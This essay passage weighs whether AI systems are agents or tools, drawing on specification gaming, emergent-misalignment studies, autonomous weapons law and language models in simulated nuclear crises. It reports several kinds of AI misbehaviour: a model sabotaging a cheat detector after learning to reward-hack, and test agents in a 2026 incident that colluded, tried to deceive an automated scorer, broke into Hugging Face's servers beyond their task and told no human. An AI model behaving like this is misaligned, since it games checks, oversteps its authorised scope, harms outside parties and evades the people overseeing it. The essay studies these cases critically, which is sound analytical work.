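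All this is a rule about who may hold rights, not a finding about machines. Neither court examined what DABUS could do. The British judges accepted Thaler's account of it and still ruled against him, so a far more inventive system would have lost too. The American office would apply the word "instrument" in its guidance to any AI system, so the guidance isn't evidence that AI is only a tool. There would be good reasons for the rule even if machines invented everything, since a patent is a reward meant to encourage people to invent, and a machine that can't own property has no use for one.

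### Whether an agent has to invent

Agency does not require invention, although Harari lists it among the things that make AI an agent. A cat that stalks a mouse the way cats always have is acting as an agent, and most of what people do in a day is equally unoriginal.

Invention also doesn't seem to be sufficient for agency. Evolution produced eyes, wings and the navigation system of *Escherichia coli*, all new to history and some better than anything engineers have built. It did this through random variation and selection, without representing a goal or choosing between options. Engineers have used the same method. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. A program found the shape by randomly mutating designs and keeping those that scored best in a simulation. The antenna was a real invention, and it worked, but hardly anyone would call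 the program an agent for producing it.

One could object that evolution doesn't invent, because inventing means making something for a purpose. That may well be the better use of the word. But one would then have to show that a system has purposes before saying it invented anything, so its inventions could no longer be evidence that it is an agent. AlphaGo may meet this stricter definition, because it selected move 37 for what would follow from it. If so, it was an agent because it selected moves this way, and it would have been just as much an agent if it had played the ordinary move.

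## Behaviour the makers did not intend

AlphaGo's makers did not choose move 37, but they were glad of it. Harari worries more about machines that do things nobody wanted. He prefers to call AI "alien" rather than "artificial" intelligence. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told Roll that "artificial" suggests an artefact that people control, whereas AIs do things that people neither control nor predict.

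People also fail to predict machines that nobody would call agents. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings at 5 to 6, so the bomb was two to three times as powerful as expected. The details of the mistake were still classified in 2014, but the usual explanation is that the designers expected only the lighter of the fuel's two lithium isotopes to add much to the explosion, and the heavier one reacted too.

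Fallout came down on inhabited islands, and the Americans had to evacuate 236 people. It also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September.

The Castle Bravo bomb far exceeded its makers' intent, but it did not act on its own. The lithium would have reacted the same way whatever anyone expected, and a physicist who had measured that reaction beforehand would not have been surprised. Surprising its makers is therefore not enough to make a machine an agent. Otherwise the bomb, Harari's favourite example of a mere tool, would count as one because of a gap in its designers' knowledge of physics.

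### Five kinds of unintended behaviour

Suppose a company lets Harari's talking coffee machine learn and gives it one point for every cup its owner takes from the tray. The machine could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A valve sticks and floods the counter | The flooding stops when someone replaces the valve |
| Side effect | The grinder wakes the baby | With a silent grinder, the machine would make the same coffee and earn the same points |
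| Specification gaming | The machine pours half-size cups, so the owner takes twice as many | It pours full cups once the points are for volume |
| A learned goal that differs from the intended one | In training, the owner smiled whenever they took a cup, and the machine learned to get smiles | When jokes get more smiles than coffee, it tells jokes and earns no points |
| Acting against a registered instruction | The owner has told it to serve nothing after six. It brews at seven and logs the cup as a rinse | Without the instruction, it logs the cup as coffee |

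A malfunction is a departure from the design, whereas a side effect can occur when every part works as designed. Specification gaming can also occur without a malfunction, but unlike a side effect, the unwanted behaviour earns the system points. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who collected dozens of examples, defined it in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Engineers usually call it reward hacking when the specification is a reward in training.

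Specification gaming and a wrongly learned goal can look the same while the system keeps earning points. Telling them apart requires a test that separates the points from the suspected goal, to see which one the system follows. Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 on a program that had learned a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to reach the end, even though this no longer earned points.

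An instruction is "registered" here if it affects what the system does. The late cup of coffee is weak evidence that the instruction was registered, because the machine may have failed to apply the rule, as a chatbot asked not to mention elephants sometimes mentions one. The false log entry is much better evidence, because it would have served no purpose if the owner had never given the instruction.

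A stuck valve or a noisy grinder can be explained without mentioning goals. The half-size cups make sense only given the points, but the machine itself may not represent the points. In the 1990s the computer scientist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures, selecting the fastest in the hope that they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and fell over, which covered a lot of ground quickly. These creatures had no goal, even though the selection process favoured speed. In the case of the smiles, it is much harder to avoid attributing a goal to the machine, because anyone who assumes it is trying to get smiles can predict the jokes before seeing them. The false log entry requires both a goal and some representation of the rule that stands in the way of that goal.

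### Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar

Harari's account of Myanmar is mostly accurate about Facebook, but its claims about the company's algorithms go beyond the evidence. A fact-finding mission sent by the United Nations Human Rights Council to investigate the violence against the Rohingya reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Reuters reported the same year that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, which fits Harari's remark about its headquarters.

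But the UN mission did not establish how much of the violence was due to Facebook. It said this still needed an independent and thorough examination, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Much of the hatred came from an organised campaign. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of Myanmar's military personnel had run pages under false names for years. Harari accepts that the hatred was much older than Facebook, but argues that users were also posting cooking lessons and Buddhist sermons on compassion, and that the algorithms promoted the conspiracy theories instead.

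Amnesty International supported that claim in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. It cited an internal company memo from 2019, according to which recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. The memo is a damaging admission, but it concerns Facebook worldwide and dates from two years after the worst of the killing. It makes Harari's account plausible but doesn't show how many people in Myanmar saw a hateful post because software had ranked it highly.

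Harari also says, in The Singju Post's transcript, that the algorithms "deliberately" spread these stories, but there is no evidence that they did so deliberately. The killings were a side effect, since they did not count towards the algorithms' goal. Promoting hateful posts did raise engagement, and the software would have stopped showing them if people had scrolled past. Whether this was also specification gaming depends on what the company wanted. It was if engagement was supposed to show that people valued what they saw, because the algorithms raised engagement without serving that purpose. It was not if the company simply wanted people to spend more time on the site. In either case, the software needed to represent only how long people were likely to keep looking, not the Rohingya or hatred.

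### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known example of specification gaming is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

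This program has a better claim to having a goal than Sims's falling towers, because it learned from the results of its own moves and steered back to the targets from wherever a collision had left it. However, it did not break any instruction. Its designers wanted a victory but had asked for points. Only they could notice the difference, because the program had no information about races and could not have registered that it was supposed to finish one.

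### Bad code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found unintended behaviour that nobody had rewarded. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security hole and no warning about it. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

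A model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers had rewritten the requests so that the user asked for the security holes, for instance to teach a class about them. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change. The model apparently changed because the answers in its training examples were harmful to someone who had asked for help.

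Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) repeated the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, even from some very small models. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

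It is doubtful that any of this behaviour shows a learned goal. The program that ran past the coin kept reaching the end of new levels, but Betley's model mostly gave single answers to single questions, and four in five of those were acceptable. OpenAI's finding suggests that the extra training made the model more likely to write like a malicious character. Asking what such a character would want makes the model's answers a little easier to predict, but sometimes writing like the character doesn't mean the model has the character's goals.

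A later experiment at Anthropic comes closer to showing a goal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests where these cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the program about 12 per cent of the time. The sabotage had a purpose, since a weaker detector would let more cheating through. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the other bad behaviour, though the model still cheated. As with the insecure code, how badly the model later behaved depended on whether the training made the act look like a betrayal.

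### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued the year before against building fully autonomous agents. The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at hacking. Each agent has to use a known weakness in a program it is given to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

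METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

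It began with tasks that the agents could not do. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help. Within hours, other agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read ExploitGym's documentation and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had got the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. By 11 July, some had got into Hugging Face's systems, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

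OpenAI's version of the scorer looked only at the flag and had no such check, so the agents could have passed at any time by submitting the flag they had calculated. OpenAI remarks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all of this for no improvement in their scores.

METR found that the agents joined more often for information about the scorer than for answers to copy. It analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned getting hold of shared infrastructure or passwords. Only 21 mentioned helping the others. Most agents had several reasons, but METR identified the scorer as the main one for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

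These figures are rough. There was far too much text for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the sorting. METR had no time to inspect the results in detail. METR also could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators, since other copies of it had taken part in the attack.

The evidence that the agents had registered their instructions is stronger. The task text limited them to the specified weakness and included a warning that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length, and without it they would have had no reason to disguise how they got the flag, as they tried to do. They also often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. In METR's transcript, one agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Now that the transcripts are public, it is hard to maintain the first part of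 Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

Some agents held back from certain actions. One asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent dropped the idea. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. In his summary of the joint findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) stresses that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They aimed nearly all their trickery at the automatic scorer and security software.

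### Agents with a goal, or a badly run test

It is difficult to describe the incident without writing that the agents wanted or believed something, and one reading takes those words literally. On that reading, the agents had the goal of getting a passing score and kept it for days while changing almost everything about how they pursued it, trying another route when one failed. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent, which still had a large budget, worried that ending its run early wasn't worth it, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

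The agents' mistake about the scorer also supports this reading. An agent that already had the right flag but kept looking for a way to disguise its origin was responding to a check that existed only in its own account. Like the knights in Taylor's Grail example, the agents can't have been guided by signals from something that didn't exist, so anyone predicting their next action had to know what they believed. A language model's written reasoning may not cause its actions, but here the actions fit the reasoning, because without the false belief the agents had no reason not to submit the flag.

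On the other reading, OpenAI ran a careless test of a powerful program. It set tasks that had no solution and provided no good way to give up. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI's training had also encouraged the habits it later deplored. The company found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the run had reinforced it. It thinks the agents' habit of contacting one another came from earlier training in teamwork.

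OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI says its monitoring system, which was not running during this test, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

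This account comes entirely from OpenAI, and a company may prefer to say that it ran a bad test than that it built a dangerous model. But OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models' aims were wrong) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

That is probably right, because the readings answer different questions. The faults in the test explain why the agents had a motive and an opportunity to cheat. They don't explain why the agents went to Hugging Face in particular, or why the attack slowed among agents that had found nothing useful there. Explaining that requires knowing what the agents were looking for. Castle Bravo was also a badly prepared test of something powerful, but physicists could explain it fully once they understood the lithium. A full explanation of the agents' behaviour has to include their plan as well as OpenAI's mistakes.

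The drop by a factor of 100 weakens one version of the first reading, that the model has a settled desire to break into things, because its behaviour depended heavily on its instructions and surroundings. The influence of other agents also weakens it. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, but carried on as soon as another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This doesn't show that the agents lacked goals, since people also do things in a crowd that they would not do alone, but it does suggest that the agents could easily pick up new goals from one another.

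### When going beyond intent is evidence of agency

"Beyond the creators' intent" can mean that a machine did something its makers had not foreseen, had not wanted or had forbidden. None of these is evidence of agency by itself. The Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded nine megatons more than predicted, which its designers neither foresaw nor wanted, and a faulty lift may open its doors between floors although safety rules forbid it.

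Unintended behaviour is evidence of agency if the system did it because of what it would lead to. Such a system would have stopped if the behaviour had led nowhere, and would have looked for another way if someone had blocked it. This is the same kind of test as moving the mouse's cheese in *Discovering Agents*. The racing boat passes in a small way, since it would have left the lagoon during training if the targets there had stopped giving points. Facebook's algorithms pass for promoting hateful posts but not for the killings. Nobody has shown that Betley's model gave its answers in order to bring anything about. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pass far more clearly than any of these, because they kept finding new routes to the same end and knew of a rule against the ones they took.

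Even so, the agents were independent mostly in how they pursued their goal. OpenAI had set the goal of passing the test and had trained them to pursue it persistently. The agents that sacrificed their own runs for the group came closest to finding a new goal, even if it came from training in teamwork.

A system can also be an agent without going beyond anyone's intent. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages, judged that the others were attacking a real company, and declined to take part. They did what their makers would have wanted, but they chose between courses of action just as much as the 700 that joined in.

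## Weapons: from the atomic bomb to autonomous drones

Harari contrasts AI with the atom bomb by pointing out that people chose the bomb's targets. The attack on Hiroshima fits that description. On 25 July 1945, General Thomas Handy issued an order that listed four Japanese cities as targets. On 5 August, an officer on the Pacific island of Tinian signed the orders for a flight to Hiroshima the next morning. William Parsons, the plane's weapons officer, waited until it was in the air to load the bags of explosive that would set the bomb off, in case the plane crashed on take-off. His assistant armed the bomb by replacing three green plugs with red ones. The bombardier aimed at a bridge in the centre of the city and released the bomb at about a quarter past eight.

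The bomb then fell for 44 seconds with nobody in control of it. For the first 15 seconds, a timer kept it from exploding too close to the plane. After that, the rising air pressure gradually bent a thin metal membrane, which at about 2,000 metres closed a circuit and let the radar altimeters trigger the bomb. The altimeters measured the height above the ground. At about 580 metres, where the designers had calculated that the blast would do the most damage, a switch closed and a gun inside the bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The whole rule was:

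explode when time since release ≥ 15 s, and height by air pressure ≤ 2,000 m, and height by radar ≤ 580 m

The fuze, which followed this rule, was an automaton like Harari's plain coffee machine. But the bomb as a whole was a tool, because people had decided where and when to use it.

The fuze could measure the bomb's height but could not change its path, so when a crosswind carried the bomb about 240 metres from the bridge, it could not steer back as a homing torpedo would have. The three conditions for detonation also did not include whether the bomb was over a city. The Americans had tested the bomb's parts by dropping versions without nuclear fuel into the sea, where the same conditions applied. Only a person could have spared Hiroshima, by changing an order or keeping the bomb in the plane.

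Harari is right about that, and he is also right that a weapon that chose its own city would be different. But he is comparing how people used one technology with what they might let another do. A missile can use a trained neural network to navigate to coordinates that an officer typed in, in which case the officer chooses the city, just as people did in 1945.

### A ladder of weapons

Weapons much cheaper than the atomic bomb leave more decisions to the machine. The table applies four of the tests drawn from Harari's claim and the arguments about it.

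| Weapon | Pursues a goal | Selects its target | Learns | Invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb | No: cannot correct its fall | No | No | No |
| Landmine | No: reacts once | Crudely: anyone heavy enough to set it off | No | No |
| Acoustic homing torpedo | Yes: keeps turning towards a noise | Partly: the crew fires it at a ship, but another noise can draw it away | No | No |
| Perimeter | No: checks conditions but steers nothing | No: officers had already assigned the missiles' targets | No | No |
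| Loitering munition that matches radar signatures | Yes: homes in on a signal | Yes: any matching radar in its search area | No | No |
| Drone with learned target recognition | Yes: keeps its target in view | Depends on how its crew uses it | Before use | No |

In 1943, the German navy began using a torpedo that steered towards the sound of propellers. Allied ships soon towed noisemakers, and the torpedoes followed those instead. The torpedo could also home in on the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. By the standard of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", published the same year, the torpedo pursued a goal, but that goal was a loud noise, and only the crew cared whether it came from an enemy ship.

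Soviet engineers built Perimeter in case an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. It went into service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from people who had worked on it. It operated only if the leadership switched it on in a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for working links to the military command. If it found explosions and no links, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

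The designers also considered a version without the officers, but by Hoffman's account the Soviet Union did not build it. Even that version would have determined only *whether* to retaliate, because people had programmed the targets into the missiles. By contrast, people decide to lay a landmine, the crudest weapon below the bomb in the table, and its mechanism determines whom it kills. The table therefore ranks weapons only by technical sophistication. Perimeter is more sophisticated than a landmine and could have ended most of human civilisation, but it does not select its targets.

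A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, can search for hours. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radar types, and dives at a radar whose signal matches. The people who launch it know the area and the type of radar, but not necessarily which radar it will hit.

If deciding requires representing what would follow from each option, none of this selecting is deciding. The mine does not represent anyone's death. The Harpy compares a signal with a library but does not compare outcomes, so it would dive at a radar beside a hospital as readily as at one in a desert. Harari's imagined drone, which could choose between two buildings, would decide in this sense only if the difference between the two results affected its choice. Someone could build such a drone, but a weapon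 can kill people whom nobody picked out even without this ability.

### Where people stop choosing

The last row of the table reads "depends" because the same trained network can leave the choice of target to a person or make it itself. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link before the drone arrives. Suppose a pilot marks a tank on the screen and the network keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres. The pilot has chosen the target, and the network follows its shape, as it learned to do in training. Now suppose the crew sends the drone over a ridge with instructions to attack the first tank it finds. The machine now selects the target, though it has learned nothing new. An outsider who examined the wreck might not be able to tell which had happened. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes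 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

Software can also select targets when a person still fires every shot. Harari says that in Gaza AI mattered less for autonomous weapons than for choosing targets that people then attacked. He found two accounts of how Israel used it. In one, soldiers bombed what the software identified, with very little checking. In the other, the software flagged a building nobody had considered, and analysts reviewed all the evidence before anyone bombed it. He was not sure which account to believe and thought practice had probably varied during the war.

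The two accounts describe the same software and the same kind of approval, but differ on whether the approval affects anything. An army could test this by adding deliberate mistakes to the list of proposed targets and counting how many the analysts reject. If they reject almost none, the software is selecting the targets, even though a person approves each one.

How much of the decision people hand over to a weapon also depends on the range of possible targets they leave it. That range depends on the area the weapon covers, how long it stays active and how its target is described. An anti-personnel mine covers a few centimetres of path but may stay active for decades, so it can kill people born after the war ended. The Harpy covers a far larger area for a few hours but targets only radars.

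With learned recognition, a wide area also makes mistakes more likely. Take an invented drone whose network recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. Its crew sends it over a district with 4 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles. If it inspected everything, it would find

4 × 0.9 = 3.6 tanks and 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 other vehicles

so only about 15 per cent of what it took for tanks would be tanks. If the crew instead sends it to a field with the same 4 tanks and 10 other vehicles, the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.1, and about 97 per cent of its matches are right. The network is equally accurate in both cases. The people who drew the boundary made the difference, which is a reason to regard limits on area and time as a form of human control and not just as red tape.

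### Why a mine may be an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. If it engages only targets that an operator has selected, the directive classifies it as semi-autonomous. The drone that follows the marked tank is therefore semi-autonomous, and the one sent over the ridge is autonomous.

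The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, a heat pattern or a weight. The person therefore doesn't choose the specific target and may not know what it will be.

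Neither definition mentions learning, invention or intelligence, and A News notes in its summary of the debate that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI. An ordinary landmine seems to meet both definitions. Somebody activates it, its sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is "anything over ten kilograms". The Red Cross accepts this and describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The American directive says that it does not apply to mines, which suggests that its definition does not obviously exclude them.

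A radar operator sets off the Harpy by switching on the radar, much as a victim sets off a mine by walking onto it, so the objection that a mine doesn't select anyone could also be made about the Harpy. A stricter definition could require the weapon to search for its target or choose among several. That would exclude the mine, but it might also exclude an automatic gun that guards a gate and fires at whoever approaches, which most people would want to include.

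These definitions suit people who want to limit weapons, because a civilian's main concern is whether somebody checked who was there. They are a poor guide to agency. A mine is more autonomous than a guided missile in that it runs without an operator, but the missile corrects its course, while the mine does nothing until someone steps on it.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments are debating in Geneva whether to add a protocol on these weapons, and whether it should be binding.

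Early on 21 November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will use the two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

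Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, by the campaign's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can stop a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states had called for negotiations.

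Countries have bypassed the convention before. In the 1990s, its members tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Countries that wanted a ban negotiated one elsewhere and finished it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Countries could also negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention, but it might lack the countries that build most of these weapons.

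The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The Los Angeles Times reports that it contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. These weapons can be unpredictable in two ways. Engineers can predict exactly what a mine will do when someone steps on it, but not who will step on it. With a trained network, they may also be unable to predict what it will identify as a tank. Harari's view that AI is by definition impossible to fully anticipate concerns only the network's own behaviour. If he were right, and the treaty banned every weapon that nobody could *fully* predict, it would ban any weapon that selected its targets with what he calls AI. The Red Cross's standard is presumably less strict, since commanders cannot fully predict the effects of ordinary artillery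 either.

### Who may launch nuclear weapons

Some governments have made stronger promises about human control of nuclear weapons than they will make about drones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over that decision. These are political statements that nobody can enforce, and they are hard to verify because no government shows outsiders its launch procedures.

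The three-country declaration is broader because it includes the word "informing". A president who has to decide within minutes depends heavily on what the warning systems report. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The system could not launch anything, but if Petrov had passed its report on as genuine, people would have made every later decision on the basis of a false warning.

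Automation can also give people more time to decide. Some of those who worked on Perimeter argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack proved real. Without it, the leader might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. This argument depends on the sensors and the officers in the bunker working properly during a nuclear attack, in conditions that nobody could rehearse.

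### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces already use AI in intelligence analysis and planning, where its output could influence a decision to launch missiles, though nobody proposes letting language models launch them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three models reason about escalation by having them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

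On each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its rival's next move. It then announces an intended action and chooses its actual one, which may differ. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 options that run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models see these options described in words, while the software scores them from −95 to 1,000. The side that picks the more violent option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead ends the game. When a model chooses a nuclear option, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software replaces it with an option up to three steps higher. The software tells only the affected side that this was an accident.

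| Model | Games in which it made a move scored 450 or more | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed the most when the scenario set a final turn. Without a deadline, it held back while its rivals took territory, and its highest move in a game had a median score of 175, in the range of alerts and posturing. With a deadline, the median rose to 900. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

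Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. But this figure counts every move scored 450 or more, and merely threatening a strategic attack scores 850. In one game Claude wrote that it was choosing that threat "while staying below actual nuclear use". Some of these games may therefore contain threats but no explosion.

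All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its lesser moves, a final warning and a campaign of nuclear strikes. A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text repeatedly says it did not.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this remarkable and somewhat alarming, but the rules made it likely. The more violent side gains territory, so a player that offers a concession will usually lose ground at once. There is also no option that lets the two sides settle the dispute and both count as winners. The briefings encouraged boldness too, by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool.

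Payne responds to the charge that his prompts shaped the models' behavior by noting that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much of their shared readiness to escalate came from the game. To find that out, he would need to change the scoring or have people play under the same rules. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that study used a different game.

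Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to GPT-5.2's change.

The study bears on whether such models decide, because they forecast a rival's move and write down reasons before choosing their own. The software passes each forecast to the stage where the model picks its move. But Payne did not run the direct test, which would be to alter the forecasts and see whether the moves changed. His evidence is mixed. Claude wrote of staying below all-out war and always did, whereas GPT-5.2, in games without a deadline, wrote that its restraint was losing it territory but kept holding back.

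### Power without agency

The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people within four months. It fails all four tests in the table. Castle Bravo was about a thousand times as powerful but no more of an agent. The models in Payne's study pursued a goal over many turns and changed their methods when the situation changed, but they affected only numbers in a computer. A thing can therefore have a great deal of power and very little agency, or the reverse.

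Agency arguably requires some power, but only a little. Dung counts efficacy among his five dimensions of agency, and something that could affect nothing could hardly act. A bacterium's power to swim towards sugar is enough. Beyond that minimum, more explosive doesn't make a weapon more goal-directed or better at planning.

The two are harder to separate in practice because a system's power depends on what people connect it to. Harari compares AI to a tax lawyer, who would be weaker than any lion on the savannah but has enormous power inside the American legal system. If somebody connected Payne's models to real missiles, the models would gain that power without any change to their weights.

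An agent may also find such connections for itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face searched for other people's passwords, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had no means of obtaining more uranium than the 64 kilograms its makers put in it.

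## Whether an agent can still be a tool, and who answers for it

Even if some AI systems are agents, people may still be using them as tools, the way a submarine crew uses a torpedo that steers itself.

### Living tools

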